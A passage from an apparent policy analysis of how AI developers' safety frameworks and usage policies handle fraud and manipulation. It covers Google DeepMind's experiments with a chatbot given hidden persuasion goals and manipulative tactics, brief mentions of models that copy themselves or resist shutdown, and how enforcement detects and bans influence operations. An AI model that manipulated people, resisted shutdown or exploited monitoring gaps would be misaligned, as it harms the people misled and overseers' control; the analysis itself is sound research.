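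Fraud could be net new for the same reason as persuasion. The crime itself is not new, since criminal gangs were already running scams on an industrial scale in 2021. Many of them relied on compounds in South-East Asia where large numbers of people, some held by force, wrote to victims. A gang that replaced these workers with a model could run the same scam at a much lower cost. Such a change in cost meets the criterion as OpenAI words it, but an improvement only in the spelling of scam messages would not.

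Fraud most clearly fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Losses build up over months, and victims and banks notice well before the total reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Individual victims may never get their money back, but developers can ban accounts and banks can stop payments before most of the harm happens.

This probably best explains why OpenAI leaves fraud out, though the company considers accumulated harm elsewhere in its framework. One reason it gives for the High threshold in cybersecurity is that a model could increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks". One of its Research Categories covers models that can copy themselves, resist being shut down and commit crimes that "collectively" cause severe harm. A group of AI agents that each ran small scams could fall into this category if people could not easily shut them down.

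The criteria make it difficult to include harms that people can notice and interrupt in time, but they do not rule out adding up small harms.

### Meta's different answer

Meta reached a different conclusion about fraud than OpenAI did, using almost the same criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that it based its criteria partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. The February 2025 version of that framework also required a risk to be plausible, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Yet Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes included widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale. Meta placed these scams under cybersecurity, beside attacks on well-protected corporate networks.

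Meta did not explain how scams met the requirement about speed. It may have included them because it was publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A company that does this cannot monitor how people use their copies or ban them from using the model, so it has to act before release if it wants to prevent scams. OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes more sense for models that customers reach through its own servers.

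### What other developers say

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, explained the usual reasoning more fully in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum considers frameworks especially useful when a model makes a risk worse than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible way for it to happen, and the effects could be sudden or irreversible. It found growing consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour.

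The Forum's explanation of why speed matters is the best argument for the current division. Some extreme risks give too little warning for a developer to react, so safeguards have to come first. A company that makes a mistake about a pathogen, for example, may have no chance to correct it. Complaints about fraud, however, start to arrive before most of the possible losses occur, so a company that makes a mistake about scams can quickly tighten its filters. But this depends on the company seeing the warnings and acting on them.

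The Forum also argues that countries generally agree about the risks that frameworks cover, while culture may affect how people see other AI risks. This is a better reason to leave out political persuasion than fraud, because governments disagree about what counts as disinformation, but theft by deception is a crime almost everywhere.

The Forum's severity threshold is lower than OpenAI's. It gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage, and notes that the British government's risk register uses a similar figure in pounds. At $8,000 per victim, scammers would need 2.5 million victims to reach $20 billion, a tenth as many as under OpenAI's definition.

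The choice of baseline also affects whether fraud can qualify. Microsoft and Amazon compare a new model with tools that are already available. If last year's models write good scam messages, this year's model adds little, and the same may be true next year. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", in which each model increases the risk slightly and the total keeps growing, but no model crosses a threshold. OpenAI avoids part of the problem by using 2021 as a fixed baseline.

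Anthropic says it wants to keep its framework focused on its most central measures, and it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A disinformation campaign that destabilised many governments might meet this definition, but ordinary fraud would not.

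Since 2024, Google has described its framework as a complement to its existing responsibility and safety practices. It later added harmful manipulation to the framework, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the company's improvements.

The frameworks that Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025 kept closer to the Forum's three areas. All three companies prohibit fraud in their customer terms. The table shows where each developer mainly deals with these harms. Its entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on 2025 documents.

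| Developer | Fraud | Influence operations and election interference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy; its legal-compliance framework also covers theft by an autonomous model | Usage policy; also listed in its legal-compliance framework |
| Anthropic | Usage policy | Usage policy |
| Google DeepMind | Usage policy | Safety framework for severe, large-scale manipulation; usage policy for the rest |
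| Meta | Safety framework for large-scale scams; usage policy for the rest | Usage policy |
| Microsoft | Outside the safety framework | Outside the safety framework |
| Amazon | Outside the safety framework | Outside the safety framework |
| xAI | Outside the safety framework | Outside the safety framework |

No developer in the table puts all of these harms in its main safety framework. Google DeepMind and Meta each include one of them, but only in its most extreme form.

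### Has OpenAI changed its mind?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025. Its May 2026 legal-compliance document describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory". When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the planned changes concern monitoring, security and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. The announcement does not mention persuasion or fraud. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the 2025 announcement as the description of its framework.

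OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra acts more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when users ask it to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. This result comes from the company's general safety tests, which measure whether a model avoids giving harmful help. Tests under OpenAI's catastrophic-risk framework instead measure how much a model could help an attacker if it did not refuse.

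The difference matters because scammers can hide their purpose. A model that refused every explicit request for help with fraud would score well on a test of refusals, even if it wrote excellent scam letters for people who didn't state their purpose. A test like MakeMePay could show how much money those letters might bring in.

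## What happened when manipulation was put into frameworks?

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It puts harmful manipulation on the same short list of risks as biological weapons. Two months later, Google DeepMind set a capability threshold for manipulation, and it has since published experiments with more than 10,000 participants. OpenAI and Anthropic list the risk in documents they wrote to comply with the law, but OpenAI has set no threshold for it.

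### The European Code of Practice

Signing the Code is voluntary, though the AI Act applies to developers either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to assess manipulation. Meta refused to sign.

Signatories follow a structured process to draw up their own list of systemic risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) presents this process alongside the companies' frameworks. Signatories must also always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer has to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and keep adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

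The Code defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The full definition, which appears in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer can count many small acts of manipulation together.

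In *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the reference to democratic processes but called the wording too vague, especially on elections and civic participation. It also objected that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation. This could matter because a developer that tested only how well its model wins arguments would miss deceptive messages that don't have to be persuasive, such as one that gives voters the wrong polling day.

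### Google DeepMind's threshold

Flynn, King and Dragan announced the threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if the additional harm that results could reasonably be expected to be severe in scale.

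The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this avoids part of the "risk creep" problem. But Google can still consider rival models when deciding whether to release its own. If another company already offers an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk.

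The wording does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it gives no figure for "severe". Google could therefore add up small harms, but nobody outside the company can tell how many would count as severe.

If a model did reach the threshold, Google would have to build safeguards and test them. It would also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would have to agree before the model could be released to the public. In principle, manipulation can therefore hold back the release of a Google model, as persuasion could at OpenAI until April 2025.

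Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still labels the threshold "exploratory" and warns that Google may change it substantially. The framework recommends Security Level 2+ for the model's weights, which is the second level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Google gives two reasons for not recommending more expensive security. Harm from manipulation would happen more slowly than some other harms, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google doesn't name these defences, but they presumably include teaching people to recognise scams and exposing fake accounts.

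These reasons have not led to weaker security for manipulation than for other kinds of misuse. Google recommends the same level for models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even though it considers some biological weapons hard to defend against, because it thinks the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. It recommends a higher level only for models that speed up or automate AI research.

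Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a tier below its main thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. Google set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that might evade human oversight. It set none for manipulation or cyberattacks, though it may add more as its research develops. Until then, a model that could help someone swing a city election might fall below the only threshold Google has set for manipulation.

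*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, welcomes the lower tier but criticises Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm. The commentary also points out that the framework does not identify who can block a release. Both gaps would make it harder to predict how Google would respond to a risk as gradual as manipulation.

### Experiments on 10,101 people

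Google tests for manipulation by letting its models talk to people and measuring what those people then believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

The participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them, the control group, then turned over cards with short written arguments. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Everyone then gave their opinion again.

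Both the cards and the chatbot favoured one side. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. One version of the instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics, while the other named no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

The studies covered three topics in each country:

- **Public policy:** participants considered a national question, such as whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters or whether India should replace farm subsidies with cash payments.
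- **Finance:** participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one.
- **Health:** participants chose between two food supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked better and the other had fewer risks.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on their new opinions. They asked participants to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and then to put part of their bonus into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

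The table compares the two versions of the chatbot with the cards. It counts only statistically significant differences.

| Topic | Held their first view more strongly | Switched sides | Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | No difference |
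| Finance | More often with both, and most often with the manipulative version | More often with both versions | No difference | More often with both versions |
| Health | Less often with the goal-only version | More often with the manipulative version | No difference | No difference |

Gemini had the most influence in finance and the least in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people understand investment details better than cards could. In the health studies, participants found the chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because Gemini's built-in safeguards made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users.

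The researchers then had another AI model count eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions, and in 8.8% of replies from the goal-only version. These rates are approximate, because the model that did the counting was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

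Using more of these tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more influential. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, and vilifying other groups was correlated with more change in beliefs. These findings are weak evidence about which tactics work, because they are correlational and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

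Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to take action or commit money on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their initial view. A developer that tested its model only on Americans could therefore misjudge the risk elsewhere.

### From an experiment to a severe harm

The studies show that developers can measure a model's influence on people before release, but they are less informative about whether a model has reached Google's threshold.

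One difficulty is that the researchers counted every change of belief, whether it came from manipulation or from a good argument. The goal-only version used far fewer manipulative tactics but did about as well on most measures in policy and finance. A filter that removed those tactics might therefore leave much of the model's influence in place, and the rest would be hard to remove without making the model worse at explaining things.

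The stakes in the experiments were also low, because causing participants serious harm would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, and they treat the small effects in their studies as a sign of that risk. California's single-incident test does not allow harms to be added up in this way.

But the total harm also depends on how many people the model will influence, which the experiments cannot show. Suppose that 10% of people put money into a worthless fund after reading about it, and that 15% do so after talking to a chatbot. Researchers would report an odds ratio of about 1.6, which is the odds of investing after talking to the chatbot divided by the odds after reading. If a scammer holds 1,000 such conversations, the chatbot creates 50 extra victims. With 10 million conversations, an equally capable chatbot creates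 500,000, and if each loses $2,000, the extra losses come to $1 billion.

Google's threshold depends both on a model's ability, which Google can test, and on harm at severe scale, which also depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach. The wording does not specify how large an effect in an experiment would meet the threshold. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model had not reached it.

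The experiments tested Gemini as the manipulator in a private conversation, but not as a tool for writing posts that other people then spread, which is the usual form of an influence operation. Google's threshold refers to interactions with the model. Someone who reads a fake news story that Gemini wrote has not interacted with Gemini, so even a very successful campaign of this kind might not meet the threshold.

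King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google plans to extend the research to audio, video and AI agents, and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. It has also released the study materials, so other developers could run the same tests on their own models.

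### OpenAI's list without a threshold

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal-compliance document it published in May 2026, treats manipulation very differently from the other three risks on the European list. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of model ability, with examples of each, and estimates how severe and likely the harm would be.

It does neither for manipulation. The section on manipulation is a single paragraph that refers to "this risk tier" without describing one, and repeats OpenAI's view that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with these risks.

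The missing tiers weaken OpenAI's commitment not to release a model whose remaining risks are too high. OpenAI consults the tiers for each kind of risk when it makes that decision, but it has none for manipulation. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may give European regulators more detail. But OpenAI describes its approach as being at an early stage, which suggests that it doesn't have a finished set of tiers in private.

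OpenAI has a reasonable argument for relying on monitoring. An investigator who finds 500 linked accounts posting the same political message has much better evidence of an influence operation than a tester who knows only that a model writes well. Google's experiments partly support this argument, since they do not cover such campaigns.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot that manipulates people in conversation, because developers can test for that in advance, as OpenAI itself used to do.

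A developer can test a model before release and also monitor its use afterwards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting between the Commission and the Code's signatories, where the Commission's AI Office discussed how information about how models are used in the real world could complement tests before release. OpenAI's preference for monitoring would make more sense if the company also explained what it would have to find before it restricted or withdrew a model. The framework sets no such threshold for manipulation.

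### Anthropic, xAI and a template with a gap

Anthropic also has two documents, a voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for legal requirements. Its December 2025 announcement of the compliance framework was mainly about California's law. The summary in that announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a website about its safety practices, had almost the same list but included harmful manipulation.

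Anthropic may have added the category in between or left it out of the earlier summary. Either way, the category fits the European Code better than SB 53. The voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

This separation allows Anthropic to assess manipulation for regulators without treating it as a catastrophic risk in its own policy. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it was already emphasising other dangers, singling out the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

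xAI's position is less clear. It accepted the duty to assess manipulation when it signed the safety chapter, but its August 2025 framework, published a few weeks later, left influence operations out.

METR's example framework suggests why companies find the category difficult. It is a template for a hypothetical developer, and METR published versions of it in August and November 2025. METR suggested specific tiers for other risks. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the first tier if it can solve, half the time, a problem that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, the August version calls for a measurable tier but leaves the definition blank.

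METR did suggest safeguards for manipulation in that version. It said developers should monitor conversations, work with social media platforms and other businesses that use the model, publish a usage policy that bans manipulation, and avoid training the model to influence people secretly. A trust and safety team could already do most of this. Putting manipulation into a framework may therefore change who is responsible for the risk more than it changes the safeguards.

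The signatories have not settled these questions either. They were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios at their third meeting with the Commission, in March 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### Does manipulation include fraud?

Google has made the largest practical change so far. It now has a threshold, a testing method and a process that could delay a release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the main change is a documented duty to assess the risk. None of the three has made fraud a separate category, so whether these changes affect fraud depends on how broadly each company interprets "manipulation".

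The European definition of manipulation could cover fraud, since scammers use deception to change people's behaviour, and a gang with 300,000 victims has arguably targeted a large population. A developer could also add fraud to its own list of systemic risks, as a risk to public security or to society as a whole. But fraud is not one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess, so a company that decides fraud is not a systemic risk can leave it out.

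Google's threshold would cover some scams but not others. An AI agent that persuades victims to hand over their savings is changing behaviour in a high-stakes context through its own conversations. A gang that sends victims letters written by a chatbot might fall outside the threshold, because the victims never interact with the model.

OpenAI's examples of manipulation are all political, and its compliance framework treats theft by an autonomous model as a loss-of-control risk. Anthropic's testers check whether its models will help with fraud, but as part of enforcing the usage policy.

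Google's finance studies come closest to a test for fraud before release. In half of them, a chatbot with a hidden goal in effect tried to persuade strangers to move money into a risky fund, which is how many investment scams work. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance, both of which romance scammers rely on, among the contexts that researchers have yet to test in this way.

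## How do usage policies work in practice?

Most of the fraud and covert propaganda that falls outside a company's safety framework still breaks its usage policy, and companies catch some of it. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations over two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The company has not said how many it thinks it missed.

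### The written rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid fraud, deceptive impersonation and attempts to mislead voters. They disagree about ordinary political campaigning.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban fraud and impersonation. They also forbid using a person's cloned voice or realistic image without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Users may not use OpenAI's services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", where demobilization means discouraging people from voting.

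Under OpenAI's ban on campaigning, a candidate may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech, but campaign staff may not use it to write different emails for different groups of voters, even if someone checks each email before it goes out. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

Anthropic has been relaxing its rules on campaigning. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the version of the policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 also dropped the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. A consultant may now be able to use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to write one truthful letter to farmers and another to nurses.

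Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines its rules on deception, previously spread across several sections, into one called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which covers both commercial and political deception. Customers may not hide who is behind a message, amplify it through fake accounts, or build tools for an influence operation. The new policy also bans networks of fake websites meant to sway search results and chatbots' answers. Anthropic says it had caught state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

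Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and has not changed since December 2024. It forbids "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes". It has no general ban on campaigning. Google may make exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm.

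### From a rule to a ban

Enforcement starts before release, when the company trains the model to refuse requests that break the rules and tests whether it does. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The rates were lower, at 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet, in simulated conversations where someone worked towards an influence operation over several messages.

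After release, the company runs classifiers, automated systems that check prompts and outputs for signs of a violation. Some can block or limit a reply immediately, and others flag it for review. When the misuse is rare, classifiers produce many false alarms for each correct flag. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are part of a scam, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and a company that banned people on this evidence alone would mostly ban honest customers.

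Investigators therefore look for accounts that seem to belong together, such as those that share technical details or send nearly identical prompts. Companies publish little about which signs they use. One organisation may control thousands of accounts. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to the Chinese company Alibaba, involving more than 3,500 accounts that it called fraudulent. Anthropic's complaint was about distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train another model.

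People then investigate the most serious cases. They try to work out who runs the accounts and why, and may search the web for posts or sites the accounts helped make. At Anthropic, a Threat Intelligence team does this and shares its findings with the staff who build the safeguards. Companies also use each other's work. For example, OpenAI made one of the connections in its October 2025 threat report through Anthropic's reporting.

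Companies can penalize violations without banning the customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn customers, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, says that repeated violations may lead Google to restrict a person's whole account, which for many people includes their email. Google and OpenAI both let customers appeal.

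Finally, the company may share what it found with the authorities and with other companies. A ban removes only access to the AI model, so a scammer still has a bank account and a propagandist still has followers. Banks, social networks and the police can act on those, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves which cases to pass on.

### What the companies have found

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing some of the operations they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had ten case studies, six about influence operations and one about a scam. The others covered hackers and people who used false identities to get IT jobs.

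The scams in these reports are mostly old schemes with AI added. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a criminal network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to make its existing work "more efficient and error-free". It ran a task scam, in which victims do small online jobs and then must pay to collect their supposed earnings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that the network used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent personas. OpenAI calls the usual sequence of a scam "ping, zing, sting": contact a stranger, excite or frighten them, then take their money.

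OpenAI's February 2026 report is unusual in estimating how many people one scam cheated. The scammers used a group of ChatGPT accounts to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. They then pressured the men to complete tasks that required large payments, and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month, according to Insurance Journal. The fake law firms in the same report targeted people who had already lost money to fraud.

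Most of the influence operations reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) concluded that the campaigns it had found by then had not significantly increased their audience through its services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) found no evidence that two groups of accounts, probably from China, had spread their message much beyond their own posts.

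An influence campaign may use a model for only a small part of its work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Paganini (2026) reported in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's site were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's models had not produced the site's content. The operators used ChatGPT to help with publicity, so banning their accounts left the site intact.

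Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including scams, influence operations and biological misuse. The cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one, about distillation, involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. This may be partly because people had less time to misuse the newer models. But it also suggests that scammers and propagandists can manage without the strongest model, whereas safety frameworks focus on what each new model can do.

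### OpenAI's October 2026 bans

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, that got much further than most. Both used fake but respectable-looking sources to get their stories into real news outlets.

The Russian campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators appear to have controlled a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center recruited local researchers who seem not to have known they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their original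 research.

The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes several of the resulting hoaxes. In Bolivia, the group spread a recording of a supposed water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. In Ecuador, the group spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

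NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says OpenAI considered one hoax the widest-reaching it had found because a politician responded to it. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did so. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

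The operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, including reports to their superiors about their successes, their staff's wages, and whom to hire or fire. OpenAI learned a lot about the operation from these reports, but the operators also took credit in them for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence, such as news stories and official denials.

The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NPR identified two of the outlets as Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, and the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can sign up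 to post. The operators also wrote batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like a commercial firm's work but could not identify the firm.

OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from 1 to 6 according to how far they spread. It gave its first 5 to the Russian campaign, a 4 to the Iranian articles and a 2 to the Iranian comments. Few earlier operations had scored above 2.

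These ratings measure a campaign's reach, and most of that reach may have had little to do with AI. OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russians could have run their front organisation without ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled more a few years ago.

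The case supports OpenAI's argument for monitoring in one respect, because no test before release could have shown that these people would use ChatGPT for propaganda.

Bans can also come late. The Iranian operation had been publishing for more than a year, with its earliest known article appearing in July 2025 and its latest in October 2026. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators there had got in by disguising their location. Linvill said they were using AI to do less work, and "it helped get them caught". OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the Russian campaign because the operators chose to do their paperwork on ChatGPT.

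### How this differs from a safety framework

The table compares the two kinds of rules as OpenAI and Anthropic generally apply them.

| | Safety framework | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| When the company acts | Tests and safeguards before release, then monitoring | Refusal training before release, but mostly monitoring and bans afterwards |
| Stated threshold | A level of model ability for each main risk | No threshold for total harm; one customer's violation can be enough for a penalty |
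| Power to stop a launch | Yes, under the company's own rules | None stated |
| Sign-off by leadership | Senior staff review the risk before release | Staff or automated systems decide about accounts |
| Outside testing | Some, usually by organisations the company chooses | Little |
| Published measures of success | Results of ability tests and descriptions of safeguards | Numbers of bans, selected cases and some refusal scores |
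| Legal force | California requires large developers to publish and follow one | Mainly a contract with the customer |

The tools overlap a great deal: Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers biological misuse alongside scams.

Anthropic tests models for influence operations before release, and has begun testing whether a model could run one by itself, but it has not published a score that a model must reach. If Sonnet had responded appropriately 70% of the time instead of 90%, the usage policy would not have required Anthropic to delay its release.

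European law makes the division between usage policies and catastrophic-risk frameworks less sharp. OpenAI relies on monitoring to deal with harmful manipulation, so its investigators' work helps it meet a legal duty, at least for political campaigns.

Outsiders can't easily check how well enforcement works. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who wanted to measure how many scam requests ChatGPT accepts would need permission. This rule makes sense because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over who measures its performance.

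Usage policies used to rely less on catching people afterwards. According to the changelog on its policy page, OpenAI once reviewed applications that other companies built on its models. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would use automated and manual monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. A company could hardly review every use by hundreds of millions of people in advance, but it could review the riskiest kinds of use, as OpenAI now does for some national security work.

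### What enforcement misses

A scam can consist entirely of requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's tests suggest this is a real weakness, since its models did worse in long conversations than on single requests. The companies respond by looking for patterns across many conversations and accounts. This works better against a gang that sends 10,000 similar messages than against one person who writes to a few victims. It also requires companies to examine more of what their customers write, and nearly all of those customers are honest. OpenAI says it monitors "with privacy safeguards", but there is still a trade-off between catching more scammers and leaving other people's conversations alone.

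People can also come back after a ban. In June 2025, OpenAI reported renewed activity by STORM-2035, an Iranian influence operation it had already banned. In October it reported that a Russian operation had also returned and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic say they use what they learn from each case to improve their safeguards, which should make a returning group easier to recognise if it behaves as it did before. A ban may then slow the group down and cost it money even if it doesn't end the operation. Because people return, the number of bans overstates the number of people banned, and the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 could include many belonging to the same person.

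Reselling access to a model creates a different problem, because the developer may see one busy account without knowing who is behind each request. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Applications that only use a model for some of their features are exempt. Anthropic applies its policy to people who reach Claude through authorised resellers or other companies' products. These rules make honest resellers easier to supervise but do less about unauthorised ones, which developers still have to find.

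None of this works for an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, because people who download it need no account. The October 2025 report says OpenAI was increasingly finding people who used several companies' models, so people banned by one company may switch to another's model. Sharing information with social networks helps, because they can remove a fake account whichever model wrote its posts.

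The most important figure missing from the threat reports is a detection rate. If OpenAI exposed 30 influence operations, its monitoring works very well if there were 35 in total, but badly if there were 3,000. The number of bans does not settle this either, because it can rise when abuse increases or when detection improves. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and may prefer those they understand best.

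OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than to carry them out. This is evidence that the model does some good, but it doesn't show that the good outweighs the harm. Someone who asks whether a message is a scam usually protects one person, while a scammer can send a single piece of text to thousands. OpenAI also cannot directly count the scams it fails to recognise.

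## How much fraud and abuse is done with AI?

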